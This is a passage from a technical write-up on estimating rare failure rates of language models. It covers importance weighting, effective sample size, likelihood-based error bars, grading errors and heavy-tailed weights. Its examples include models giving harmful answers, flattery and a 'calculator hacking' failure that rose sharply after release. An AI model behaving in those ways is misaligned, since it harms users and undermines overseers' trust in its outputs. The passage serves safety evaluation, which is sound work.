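This *self-normalised* estimate is slightly biased, but it is often steadier, because a sample with too many heavily weighted items inflates both the numerator and the denominator. It also works when the weights are known only up to a constant factor. In the chat-and-coding example the weights add up to 1,000, so both versions give 1.75%.

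All of these methods reuse existing outputs and come closest to what physicists do with a fixed simulation. Share weights are also the mildest of the three kinds of weight.

### Response probabilities

A language model writes a response one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, and the probability of the whole response is the product of these. The weight is therefore a product too:

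w(x) = Πₜ [p_target(xₜ given c and the earlier tokens) / p_source(xₜ given c and the earlier tokens)]

Here p_source is the probability of the response under the model that wrote it. To get p_target, the evaluator runs the target model over the finished text and records the probability it gives each token, so existing responses can be reused to evaluate a new model. The evaluator needs access to both models' token probabilities, computed with the same settings used to generate text, because settings such as temperature (how randomly tokens are chosen) change them.

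The difficulty is length. The logarithm of the weight is a sum with one term per token, so small disagreements accumulate. As an illustration, suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1, meaning that the two models typically differ by about 10% on a token, and suppose these terms are independent. For T tokens, the logarithm of the weight then has a variance of σ² = 0.01T and roughly follows a bell curve. The weights average 1 and their squares average exp(σ²), so the effective number is N × exp(−σ²). For 100,000 responses this gives:

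| Length of response | Variance of the log weight | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 tokens | 0.25 | 78,000 |
| 100 tokens | 1 | 37,000 |
| 400 tokens | 4 | 1,800 |
| 900 tokens | 9 | 12 |

A 900-token response is several paragraphs long, which is ordinary for a chat assistant and short for a coding agent. Real models may match almost perfectly on most tokens and differ sharply on a few, but the growth with length still occurs. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026), a paper on training language models, describes whole-response weights as numerically unstable for long sequences and notes that the standard practice in training is to weight each token separately. This approximation keeps the numbers manageable but does not give an unbiased failure rate for whole responses.

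Logged responses from an old model may not be a good substitute for a new model's responses, both because of their length and because the new model may fail in ways the old one almost never did. Most work with response probabilities therefore samples new outputs from a model chosen for the purpose.

### Rare outputs on random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced importance weights to the study of rare language-model outputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, but they weight the prompts rather than the responses. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always picks its most probable next token and each prompt has only one possible output. The only randomness is in the prompt, whose tokens they draw independently. They define "failure" as the model outputting one particular token, and estimate what share of these random prompts produce it.

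Wu and Hilton tested three small models, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of prompt. They first ran each model on 2³² (about four billion) random prompts to find each token's true probability, and kept as targets the tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) model calls, so few that plain sampling would nearly always find nothing. Two methods searched for prompts likely to trigger the token, sampled from those regions, and weighted each prompt by its original probability divided by its new one. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal activity or its output scores, without searching for examples. All four did better than plain sampling, though one only barely, and the weighted methods did best.

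Many of the estimates were exactly zero, because a search can fail to find any prompt that works. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by its ratio to the truth, and that score is undefined at zero, so they passed every method's estimates through a fitted formula, ax^c + b, where b keeps the result above zero. They fitted a, b and c on tokens with known true probabilities, leaving out the token under test. This is fair for comparing methods in an experiment, but an evaluator of a real model doesn't have known true rates to fit the formula to.

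### A weighted estimate for harmful responses

Angell and colleagues moved the weights to the responses. They estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a fixed query. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful responses more often, and weight each response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The altered model must fail often but in the same way as the original, or the ratios become tiny for most responses and huge for a few. Angell and colleagues keep the two models close by blending their token probabilities and by having the original model generate the later part of a response. Every token ratio in that part is exactly 1, so the weight is the product of the early tokens' ratios alone, and response length adds much less to the spread of the weights.

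Their main test used 313 harmful queries from a public benchmark, without jailbreaks, and five small open models trained to refuse such requests. Another language model judged the answers. When each model gave only its most probable answer, four of the five answered at most 1.6% of the queries harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries and Olmo-3-7B to 18%. For most of these queries, the probability of a harmful answer was low but not zero, which is the case weighting is meant for.

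Angell and colleagues then compared estimates from 1,000 weighted answers per query with estimates from 10,000 plain ones, and the two generally agreed. In further tests on flattery and made-up facts, weighting was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when failures were rarer. They report that weighting needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. They used a tenth of the queries to select one altered model per target, then used that model for all the queries, so the extra work of selecting it matters less as the number of queries grows.

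The agreement is less reassuring for the rarest failures, partly because of how the comparison treats zeros. Angell and colleagues left out every query for which none of the 10,000 plain answers was harmful, and raised any estimate below one in a million to that value. For Olmo-3-7B, the first rule leaves about 56 of the 313 queries. It also favours queries for which plain sampling happened to find more harmful answers than expected. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a query has about a 10% chance of staying in, and its plain estimate is then at least 1 in 10,000, which makes a correct weighted estimate look at least ten times too low. The second rule can hide how far too low a weighted estimate is. When the plain estimate is 1 in 10,000, the smallest that can stay in, a weighted estimate of zero counts as only 100 times too low, however badly the altered model missed the real failures.

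The evidence is good for rates of about 1 in 1,000 and above, where the plain sample contains ten or more failures, but weak below that. Some published estimates are far smaller, down to 5 in a trillion, and no feasible amount of plain sampling could check them. The comparison measures how close the estimates are to each other, but doesn't test how often an interval around the weighted estimate would contain the true rate.

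Angell and colleagues also had a language model reword 309 of the queries 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one model, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to one query rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. A stratum such as "requests about topic A" can therefore contain prompts whose failure rates differ by a factor of 100,000, and a small change in how users phrase requests could change the whole stratum's failure rate without changing its share.

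Other recent methods also generate new outputs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) addresses the same problem for systems that run code and manage files. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* samples only from the original, unaltered model and periodically shifts its sampling towards unfinished responses that seem likely to end in failure. Reichherzer and colleagues use one batch of outputs from an altered model for two estimates. In one case, they computed both a reweighted estimate and an extrapolated one from 1,024 outputs, 124 of which were failures. They report the extrapolated estimate and keep the reweighted one as a cross-check. This reuse is modest because they drew the batch with that target in mind.

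### Correcting for deliberate oversampling

The third kind of weight arises when an evaluator has plenty of conversations but can afford to grade only some of them. If a cheap classifier can guess which ones are risky, it makes sense to grade more of those. The weight is the probability of a conversation in ordinary use divided by its probability of selection:

w = p(c) / q(c)

Since the evaluator chose q, these weights can be known exactly, without estimating a target share or scoring the text with a second model.

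Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this type that has run every day for over a year at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. It estimates what fraction of all views go to posts that break a given rule. Each post's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (s^γ + ε)

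where s is a risk score from an existing safety model, γ sets how strongly the sample leans towards risky posts, and ε is a small constant that keeps posts with low scores in play. A language model then labels the selected posts. In the estimate, each post counts in proportion to its views divided by its chance of selection, which is 1/(s^γ + ε). With γ = 1, as in production, a post with a score of 0.1 counts about nine times as much as one with a score of 0.9. With γ = 2 it counts about 81 times as much. In simulations, Dobi and colleagues found the trade-off acceptable for γ between 0.5 and 2, with a sharp deterioration beyond.

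Under this scheme, failures that the classifier flags have small weights and failures it misses have large ones. Suppose it flags 5,000 of 100,000 conversations, and the evaluator grades 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ones. Each graded conversation has a weight of 5 if it was flagged and 95 if it was not. If 40 flagged conversations and one unflagged one fail, the estimated total is 40 × 5 + 95 = 295 failures, or 0.295%. The unflagged failure contributes about a third of the estimate and 90% of the sum of squared weights, so the estimate is about as precise as one based on 8.7 equally weighted failures. Without that failure, the estimate would have been 0.2%, based on 40 equally weighted failures, and would have seemed quite precise.

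Weighting magnifies grading mistakes in the same way. Dobi and colleagues calculate that, at a true rate of 0.1%, a grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items makes about half the detected violations false. If the unflagged failure in the example is one of these false detections, that single mistake has raised the estimate by almost half. When a daily figure at Pinterest jumps, the team has human experts review the detected violations that influence it most before accepting the change.

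In the ideal case, the evaluator would sample only failures, each in proportion to its ordinary probability. All the weights would then equal the failure rate, and one draw would give the exact answer. The evaluator can't do this without knowing the failures in advance, but can aim for similar weights among the *failing* transcripts. Unequal weights among harmless transcripts do not affect the unnormalised estimate. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines risk scores with strata so that the estimate depends less on the accuracy of the scores. Kim and colleagues include some draws from the ordinary distribution, which keeps the weights bounded. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which replicates test-selection methods on language models for code, uses the self-normalised estimate for some of its unequal samples,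 which adds a little bias but greatly reduces variance.

This kind of weighting can be applied to existing or new outputs. Pinterest's system grades posts that already exist. An evaluator could likewise grade logged replies, or could select only the prompts and have a new model answer them.

### Forecasts in which every weight is one

OpenAI's deployment simulation, by Williams and colleagues, gives every transcript a weight of 1. Its prompts are a uniform sample of recent traffic, and the method assumes that the mix of prompts will stay the same. The new model writes the replies, so there is no response ratio to correct for. Old replies can't be reused, however, so each new model has to answer all the prompts afresh.

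The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 60 combinations of failure category and release, the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because the actual rates range from under 1 to over 300 per 100,000 turns, and a forecast can be wrong by a factor of three and still put a category in roughly the right place in that range. A harder test is to compare the forecasts with the assumption that rates will not change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but not overall. It was most useful for larger changes, and was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

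Williams and colleagues also separated the error due to the prompts from the error due to the test environment. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the resulting rate with the real one. Because the model and prompts were the same as in deployment, any difference had to come from the environment, for example from tools that behaved differently. The full error is the environment factor multiplied by the factor for the change in prompts, and the two can partly cancel. The environment contributed more than the prompts to the largest errors, including the twentyfold miss on calculator hacking.

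Share weights act only on the prompt factor, so even perfect ones would have left most of the largest errors in place. They could help more when the prompts are older or less similar to current use. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent traffic with WildChat conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The difference roughly measures how much an outside evaluator could gain by weighting WildChat to resemble current use, provided it contains enough of the right conversations. Even recent traffic changes, since in the typical category the rates varied more from week to week within one release than between consecutive releases.

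For very rare failures, the skewed sampling that Williams and colleagues suggest could save a lot of work. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small sample to much larger deployments. With uniform sampling, an evaluator would need about 30 million draws to see a one-in-ten-million failure three times. If a classifier can find the riskiest 0.5% of traffic and all these failures are in it, an evaluator who takes half of the sample from there needs only 300,000 draws, and each failure has a weight of 0.01. A failure that the classifier missed would have a weight of 1.99 and count as much as 199 of the others. Williams and colleagues also warn that if a new model fails because of an ability its predecessor lacked, the old conversations may never trigger the failure, however the evaluator samples them.

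## Applying the method to a safety rate, step by step

The Barlow-Beeston likelihood is best suited to weights that come from shares of use, because all the transcripts in a stratum then have the same weight. This meets Barlow and Beeston's condition for weighted events, which is that the weights of one process should differ little within a bin. No published AI evaluation appears to use their likelihood, so the case for applying it to transcripts rests on analogy. The numbers in the main example below are invented.

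*A 3-Dimensional Likelihood analysis method for detecting extended sources in VERITAS* (2019) describes a gamma-ray telescope analysis that takes its background template from real observations instead of simulated events. Many combinations of energy and direction have fewer than ten times as many background events as data events, so the developers were adding the Barlow-Beeston likelihood to the analysis. The likelihood needs a finite random sample whose count in each bin is roughly Poisson, and graded transcripts can meet that requirement as well as a simulation can.

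The closest practice in AI evaluation is at OpenAI, where Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure and then counted failures after release. They score a forecast rate p by

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where K is the number of failures among N graded conversations after release, and a lower score is better. Apart from its sign and scale, this is the binomial version of the ordinary likelihood, and it treats the forecast as exact. A forecast based on three failures gets the same score as one based on three hundred if both give the same rate. Williams and colleagues do plot error bars on their forecasts, but the score doesn't use them. They also add half a failure to every forecast count, which prevents forecasts of exactly zero but doesn't record how much evidence a forecast has behind it.

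### What corresponds to what

| Particle physics | Model evaluation |
| --- | --- |
| Simulated event | Graded transcript |
| Process, such as signal or background | Stratum, such as coding or chat |
| Bin | Failure category |
| Simulated count aⱼᵢ | Failing transcripts from stratum j in category i |
| Expected count Aⱼᵢ | Average of that number over repeated samples |
| Real count dᵢ | Incidents of category i seen in deployment |
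| Strength times weight, pⱼwⱼ | Deployment conversations that one transcript from stratum j represents |

The last row is a ratio. If deployment will include 9,000 chat conversations and the sample has 5,000 chat transcripts, each transcript represents 1.8 conversations. Glüsenkamp points out that separate strengths become redundant when one trusts the weights in absolute terms, as is the case here.

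A physicist usually fits the strengths and treats the expected counts as nuisance parameters. An evaluator who knows the shares of use already has the strengths and wants the expected counts, because they determine the failure rate. The evaluator therefore avoids the problem that Alexe and colleagues found with fitting the strengths of similar templates.

The correspondence is looser in two places. First, each simulated event falls into exactly one histogram bin, but most transcripts are harmless and fall into none, and some fall into several. Second, incident reports may not label the kind of use, in which case all the strata contribute to one count per failure category. If the evaluator can label the incidents by use, each category within each stratum can be its own bin, which makes the comparison much more informative.

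The incident count also depends on what share of incidents monitoring catches. Barlow and Beeston's example of a detector that misses a known share of events applies directly. If monitoring catches half of all incidents, the evaluator halves the weights to forecast the number detected.

### The rate and its standard error

Suppose an evaluator has 5,000 coding and 5,000 chat transcripts and expects deployment to be 10% coding and 90% chat.

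| | Coding | Chat | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcripts | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Source share | 50% | 50% | |
| Target share | 10% | 90% | |
| Weight | 0.2 | 1.8 | |
| Sum of the failures' weights | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Sum of their squared weights | 1.6 | 16.2 | 17.8 |

The raw failure rate is 0.45%. The reweighted rate is 17/10,000, or 0.17%, with a standard error of √17.8/10,000, or 0.042%. The five chat failures account for about half of the estimate and 91% of its variance.

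Over all 10,000 transcripts, the effective number is 10,000²/16,400, or 6,098, which sounds like plenty. Over the 45 failures it is 17²/17.8, or 16.2. The second number determines the precision, because the relative variance of the estimated rate is

1/(effective number of failures) − 1/N

The 9,955 harmless transcripts add nothing to the weighted total and affect this formula only through N. The first term is 0.0616 and the second is 0.0001, so the relative error is 25%, the same as for an unweighted count of 16.

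The effective number over all transcripts doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on which transcripts failed. If 5 coding and 40 chat transcripts had failed instead, it would still be 6,098, but the effective number of failures would be 41. An evaluator who treats the sample as 6,098 ordinary transcripts with a failure rate of 0.17% gets a standard error of 0.053%, which is too large here. The same calculation gives a standard error that is too small when failures are concentrated among heavily weighted transcripts.

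### Before deployment, the method only supplies error bars

Before release there are no incidents to count, and the likelihood contains only the terms for the transcripts:

ln L = Σⱼ (aⱼ ln Aⱼ − Aⱼ)

Without deployment data, each term is largest when Aⱼ equals aⱼ, so the best expected counts are the observed ones, 40 and 5, and the best estimate of the rate is still 0.17%. If 10,000 deployed conversations had produced no incidents, the fit would instead lower the expected counts to 33 and 1.8.

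At this stage, the method adds a 95% interval for the rate. For each possible rate, we find the expected counts that give that rate with the smallest drop in ln L. These counts again have the form Aⱼ = aⱼ/(1 + wⱼt), but each value of t now gives a different rate. The interval ends where ln L has dropped by 1.92. At the upper end, the expected counts are 42.5 for coding and 10.6 for chat, which give a rate of 0.276%. At the lower end, they are 34.5 and 2.1, which give a rate of 0.106%.

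Kim and colleagues use the more common method for importance-weighted failure rates, which takes the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. For this sample it gives 0.087% to 0.253%. The two intervals are almost equally wide, but the likelihood interval lies higher because five chat failures are plausible if the true average is 10, but not if it is close to zero. Neither calculation measures how often such intervals contain the true rate.

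### Forecasting the number of incidents

An evaluator can also turn the estimate into a forecast of incidents in a deployment of known size. The Poisson-gamma mixture allows for both the randomness of the incidents and the sampling error in the rate. Argüelles and colleagues describe several versions, and the one used here gives the unknown average number of incidents the same mean and variance as the weighted sum. If c is the number of deployed conversations divided by the number of transcripts, then

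mean = 17c

variance = 17c + 17.8c²

The first part of the variance is Poisson noise in the deployment, and the second is sampling error in the transcripts.

| Deployed conversations | Expected incidents | Standard deviation | Standard deviation if one ignores sampling error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 17 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| 100,000 | 170 | 44 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,700 | 424 | 41 |

The two parts of the uncertainty are equal at about 9,600 conversations. In larger deployments the sampling error is the larger part, and the relative uncertainty of the forecast never falls below 25%. Ignoring the sampling error in a forecast for a million conversations would make the error bar ten times too short.

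For 10,000 conversations, the central 95% interval of the mixture is 7 to 30 incidents. If the rate were exactly 0.17%, the interval would be 9 to 26. The version with a flat prior, which did best in Argüelles and colleagues' tests, would raise the expected number of incidents from 17 to 18.

### Updating the estimate after 30 incidents

Suppose the first 10,000 deployed conversations produce 30 incidents. If the forecast rate were exact, the chance of 30 or more would be about 1 in 370, and the evaluator would have good reason to think something had changed. Including the sampling error raises the chance to about 1 in 35. Giving each stratum its own gamma distribution, as Glüsenkamp proposes for separate processes, makes it about 1 in 33. An evaluator who tracks 20 categories should expect a result this unlikely in one of them fairly often.

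If the evaluator accepts that the transcripts and the deployment share the same underlying rate, the likelihood can combine them. With one parameter for the bin, the adjustment factor is

β = (30 + 16.2) / (17 + 16.2) = 1.39

and the expected number of incidents rises from 17 to 23.6, with a standard error of about 3.5. This lies between the forecast and the observed count, because the 16.2 effective failures in the sample and the 30 real incidents both carry weight. The Gaussian constraint from Conway would give a factor of 1.34 and 22.7 incidents.

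With one parameter per stratum, the equation to solve is

30 / (1 − t) = 8 / (1 + 0.2t) + 9 / (1 + 1.8t)

The solution is t = −0.239, which gives 24.2 expected incidents. The two versions give almost the same total but distribute the adjustment very differently.

| | Expected coding failures in the sample | Expected chat failures in the sample | Expected incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the incidents | 40 | 5 | 17 |
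| One parameter for the bin | 55.6 | 7.0 | 23.6 |
| One parameter per stratum | 42.0 | 8.8 | 24.2 |

The single factor raises both strata by 39%, while the separate parameters raise chat by 76% and coding by only 5%. Chat is raised more because its count of 5 could easily be a low draw from an average near 9, whereas coding's count of 40 is fairly precise, and because each extra chat failure in the sample raises the forecast by 1.8 incidents, compared with 0.2 for a coding failure.

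The difference matters when the evaluator reuses the sample for another mix of uses. For a deployment that is half coding and half chat, the original rate is 0.45%. The single factor would raise it to 0.63%, and the separate parameters to 0.51%. Separate parameters are the better choice because they barely change the estimate for the well-measured stratum. However, the incident count doesn't show where the extra incidents occurred, and the fit attributes them to chat only because the chat estimate is less certain.

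### Sample sizes and normalisation

The likelihood models the number of failures as a Poisson count, but the evaluator chose the number of transcripts in advance, so the count is binomial. As with simulated events, the approximation makes little difference when failures are rare. In the example, the binomial formula also gives a standard error of 0.042%. At a failure rate of 40%, the Poisson error bar would be 29% too long.

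The self-normalised estimate, which divides by the sum of the weights, is also 0.17% here because the weights add up to 10,000. For a rate R, the usual large-sample approximation to its relative variance is

(1 − 2R)/(effective number of failures) + 1/(effective number of transcripts)

At R = 0.17%, the second term is about 0.3% of the total, so the Barlow-Beeston error, which omits that term, is accurate enough. At R = 50%, the first term is zero, and the effective number over all transcripts determines the precision. That effective number is therefore a reasonable measure of precision for a benchmark on which a model fails half the time, but a poor one for a rare failure.

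### Related prompts and transcripts with several failures

The formulas also assume independent transcripts, which test sets with several versions of one prompt, or several replies to it, don't provide. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to correct the standard error for such clusters. If sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score and n is the number of questions, the corrected squared error is the usual squared error plus

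(1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. Unrelated scores add nothing on average, while perfectly correlated ones make the whole cluster count as a single observation.

Miller applied the correction to three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It rose by a factor of 1.9 on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, and by only 10% on another reading test. The Python library *evalci* (2026) makes clustered errors easier to compute.

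For a weighted rate, a transcript's score is its weight if it fails and zero otherwise. When failures are rare, the correction amounts to adding up the failures' weights within each cluster and then squaring each sum. If the five chat failures all come from rewordings of one prompt, together they contribute 9² = 81 to the variance instead of 16.2. The standard error then rises from 0.042% to 0.091%, and the effective number of failures falls from 16.2 to 3.5. An evaluator can make the same correction in the Barlow-Beeston likelihood by entering each cluster's failures as one event with their summed weight.

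Drawing more replies to the same prompts doesn't remove the problem. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, puts about 90 prompts to each model many times to estimate failure rates under sustained use. Broadwater treats the replies as independent trials and acknowledges that the errors may be too small if they aren't. The number of different prompts limits the precision of a rate meant to apply to new prompts. Miller therefore recommends averaging the replies to each question and then calculating the error across questions.

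Another kind of dependence arises when one transcript fails in several categories, as can happen in Williams and colleagues' study. The rate and error for each category remain correct, but the categories' counts no longer vary independently, so multiplying their likelihoods counts some of the evidence twice. In the extreme case, where every failure in the example belongs to the same two categories, the two weighted totals add up to 34, and an evaluator who treats them as independent gets a standard error of 6.0 on the sum instead of the correct 8.4.

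Broadwater avoids this by giving each reply exactly one label from a list of mutually exclusive outcomes. If categories can occur together, the evaluator can create separate bins for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". To estimate the rate of any failure, the evaluator only needs to count each failing transcript once.

### Uncertain shares

The example takes the 10% share of coding as exact. If the share comes from a random sample of 100 conversations, it has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The failure rate is 0.8% for coding and 0.1% for chat, so each percentage point of error in the share changes the overall rate by 0.007 percentage points. The extra error is therefore 0.021 percentage points, which raises the total standard error from 0.042 to 0.047 percentage points. With a sample of 1,000 conversations, the extra error is only 0.007 percentage points and hardly matters.

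A wrong share can cause a larger error. If coding makes up 20% of deployment, the true rate is 0.24%. If it makes up 29%, we would expect 30 incidents in 10,000 conversations, so a change in the mix of uses could explain the whole surplus. The evaluator should measure the mix again before adjusting the expected counts.

Even with correct shares, the method relies on an untested assumption that the conversations within each stratum resemble those in deployment. A "coding" stratum, for example, may have the right share but consist of a kind of coding that few people still do. Sheahan and Carroll forecast failure rates from WildChat conversations that were two to three years old, and about 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the measured rate. The errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to work with tools and long tasks, which those older chats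 rarely contain. By comparison, both limits of the example's likelihood interval are within a factor of about 1.6 of the estimate.

### Grading errors

Graders make mistakes too. Let TPR be the share of real failures that the grader flags, and FPR the share of harmless transcripts that it flags by mistake. The flagged rate is then

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

If the example's grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts, about five of the 5,000 chat transcripts will be false alarms, which is as many as it flagged among them. If the grader also catches 90% of harmful transcripts, a flagged rate of 0.17% corresponds to a true rate of 0.08%.

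To correct for this, the evaluator needs the grader's error rates. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, estimate them from a small set of human labels and add the uncertainty of those estimates to the variance when testing whether a failure rate is below a limit. All the practical methods they tested did worse than a test given the exact error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines human labels and the grader's labels in a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate.

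One of Feng and colleagues' main illustrations uses 100 human labels and a limit of 25%. Rare failures require many more labels. If a grader makes no false alarms on 100 harmless transcripts, its FPR could still be as high as 3%, which is 18 times the flagged rate in the example. Measuring an FPR of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.042%, the size of the sampling error, would take about 5,600 human-labeled harmless transcripts. An evaluator could include the grader's two error rates in the Barlow-Beeston likelihood as further nuisance parameters and treat the human labels as a finite sample that measures them.

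The correction isn't always necessary. Williams and colleagues run the same graders on simulated and real conversations and forecast what those graders will flag. If the graders' error rates are the same in both settings, that forecast is still valid without the correction. The correction is needed when the forecast concerns real harm, or when incidents are counted from user complaints or by human investigators.

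### A real change that looks like noise

The Barlow-Beeston fit has no parameter for a change in the model's behaviour. If incidents exceed the forecast, the fit therefore always attributes the surplus to some combination of chance variation in the deployment and in the transcripts, however implausible that combination is.

Williams and colleagues' study forecast a calculator-hacking rate of 1.7 per 100,000. If that forecast came from about 200,000 simulated replies, the approximate number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, it rested on about three failures. The later rate of 35.2 per 100,000 corresponds to about 246 incidents in 700,000 conversations. Each simulated reply then represents 3.5 real ones, and the fit gives 194 expected incidents. That implies an average of 55 failures in the simulation, and a simulation with that average would almost never produce only three. Sampling error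 therefore can't explain the gap between the forecast and the later rate, but the fit would still return an estimate without any warning.

The evaluator should therefore calculate how probable the incident count was under the forecast before combining the two. For calculator hacking, that probability is practically zero, so the evaluator should look for the cause. A probability of 1 in 35 is less conclusive, because either bad luck or a modest change in behaviour could have produced the 30 incidents, and the total alone can't show which.

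Labelling the incidents by kind of use can help show whether sampling noise explains the surplus. If the sample happened to contain too few chat failures, most of the surplus should come from chat. The fit with separate parameters predicts about 16 chat incidents and 8 coding incidents. Suppose instead that 8 are from chat and 22 from coding. The chat count is close to its forecast of 9, but the coding forecast was 8 with a standard deviation of 3.1, so 22 is 4.5 standard deviations too high. Sampling noise is then a poor explanation, and the fit has raised the chat estimate when the surplus is in coding.

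## Heavy-tailed weights: when the effective count misleads

Every error bar given so far for a weighted sample depends on the sum of squared weights, which is computed from the same sample as the rate. This sum gives the right variance when averaged over many samples, but it can be far too small in a single sample, because most of that average may come from a few heavy transcripts that the sample doesn't contain. A sample without them gives a rate that is too low and an error bar that is too short.

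### One use in 1,000

Suppose one kind of use makes up 0.1% of source conversations but 10% of target conversations. Each of its transcripts has a weight of 100, and every other transcript has a weight of about 0.90. If the model fails in 20% of the rare-use conversations and 0.05% of the others, the true target rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.05%, or about 2.05%, and nearly all of it comes from the rare use.

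A sample of 1,000 transcripts contains, on average, one rare transcript and only 0.2 rare failures. The chance that it contains no rare failures is (1 − 0.0002)^1000, or 82%. In that case, the estimate depends only on the ordinary failures, and there are seldom more than two. This table gives the most common outcomes. Each interval is the exact Poisson interval for the number of failures, multiplied by the weight.

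| Failures in the sample | Share of samples | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 0% | 0% to 0.33% |
| One ordinary | 25% | 0.09% | 0.002% to 0.50% |
| Two ordinary | 6% | 0.18% | 0.02% to 0.65% |
| One rare | 16% | about 10% | 0.25% to 56% |

Only about one sample in six gives an interval that contains the true rate. The estimate is still unbiased, because the samples that are five times too high balance the many that are too low. But practically no sample gives an estimate near 2%, because that would take about 23 ordinary failures and samples average only 0.5.

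The true standard error is 4.5 percentage points. A sample with one ordinary failure gives an estimate of 0.09 points, a fiftieth of the true value, while a sample with one rare failure gives 10 points. The variance estimates are correct on average over repeated samples, but an evaluator has only one sample.

The effective number over all transcripts is even more misleading, because it falls as the sample starts to include the use that matters most. In 37% of samples, no rare transcript appears, so all the weights are equal and the effective number is at its maximum of 1,000. A single rare transcript cuts it to about 92, and a second cuts it to 58.

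*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) traces part of this weakness to the formula, which ignores the quantity being estimated. If an evaluator redraws a sample in proportion to its weights and then sets all the weights to 1, the effective number equals N even if every draw is a copy of the same transcript. *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2017) reports that, in simulations, a version computed for the quantity of interest identified poor estimates better. For a failure rate, that version is the effective number of failures. In the example it is usually 0, 1 or 2, which would make most evaluators cautious.

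The effective number of failures can also mislead. If ordinary use fails 2% of the time instead of 0.05%, a typical sample has 20 ordinary failures and no rare ones. The effective number of failures is then 20, more than in the coding-and-chat example, but the estimate is 1.8% and its interval, from 1.1% to 2.8%, misses the true rate of 3.8%.

### Separate and pooled parameters

The full Barlow-Beeston likelihood handles the missing failures better if the rare use has its own parameter. Suppose the sample contains one ordinary failure and no rare ones. Raising the expected number of rare failures from zero to A lowers the log-likelihood by A, so the 95% interval includes values of A up to 1.92. Each expected rare failure adds 10 percentage points to the rate, which puts the upper limit at about 19%. This limit is too high, because the sample should contain only one rare transcript on average,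 so the expected number of rare failures cannot exceed one. With that constraint, the interval runs from almost zero to about 10%. It is too wide to be useful, but it contains the true rate and shows that the sample provides almost no information about the rare use.

A single pooled parameter needs one weight for the whole bin, and the bin's only failure has a weight of 0.90. The same rule then gives an upper limit of 0.4%. The pooled likelihood does not use the fact that an unseen failure could have a weight of 100.

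The difference also affects the update after deployment. Suppose 10,000 deployed conversations produce 205 incidents, as the true rate implies. One rare transcript represents 1,000 of these conversations and one ordinary transcript represents 9. Barlow and Beeston's rule for empty bins allows the rare use a non-zero expectation because it has the largest strength, and the formula gives 0.196 expected rare failures per 1,000 transcripts, compared with a true value of 0.2. The pooled fit multiplies everything by 206/10, or about 20.6.

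Both versions roughly reproduce the incident count, but their predictions differ for other mixes of use. For a deployment with the source's own mix, the true failure rate is 0.07%. The version with separate parameters predicts 0.12%. The pooled version predicts 2.1% because it applies the increase to ordinary use as well.

Neither version helps if nobody knows the rare use exists. Its transcripts then get the same weight as all the others, and the estimate settles at 0.07% however large the sample. Separate parameters can represent missing information only about strata that somebody has listed.

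*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) shows that the effective number can be close to its maximum even when a sampler misses most of the target. Xu studies neural networks trained to draw samples from a known formula, using a target with eight separate clusters. A sampler that reproduces one cluster exactly and never visits the others has an effective number between 98% and almost 100% of its maximum, although it misses 87% of the target. Trained samplers that reached two of the eight clusters had effective numbers of 91% to 97% of the maximum and missed 78% to 87% of the target. Xu proves that the effective number depends on how well the sampler fits the region it reaches, not on how much of the target lies outside that region.

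Xu also proves that no finite number of checks at limited precision can certify that the sampler misses nothing. For any finite set of checked points, there are two targets that look the same at every point but differ almost completely in how much the sampler misses. Graded transcripts are similarly limited. They provide evidence about the kinds of use they contain, but ruling out a dangerous use that they don't contain requires another source of information.

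### The tail index

In the example, the weights have a maximum of 100, so their variance is finite and a large enough sample will eventually reveal it. Some distributions have no such maximum. If the chance of a weight above x falls roughly as

P(w > x) ∝ x^(−α)

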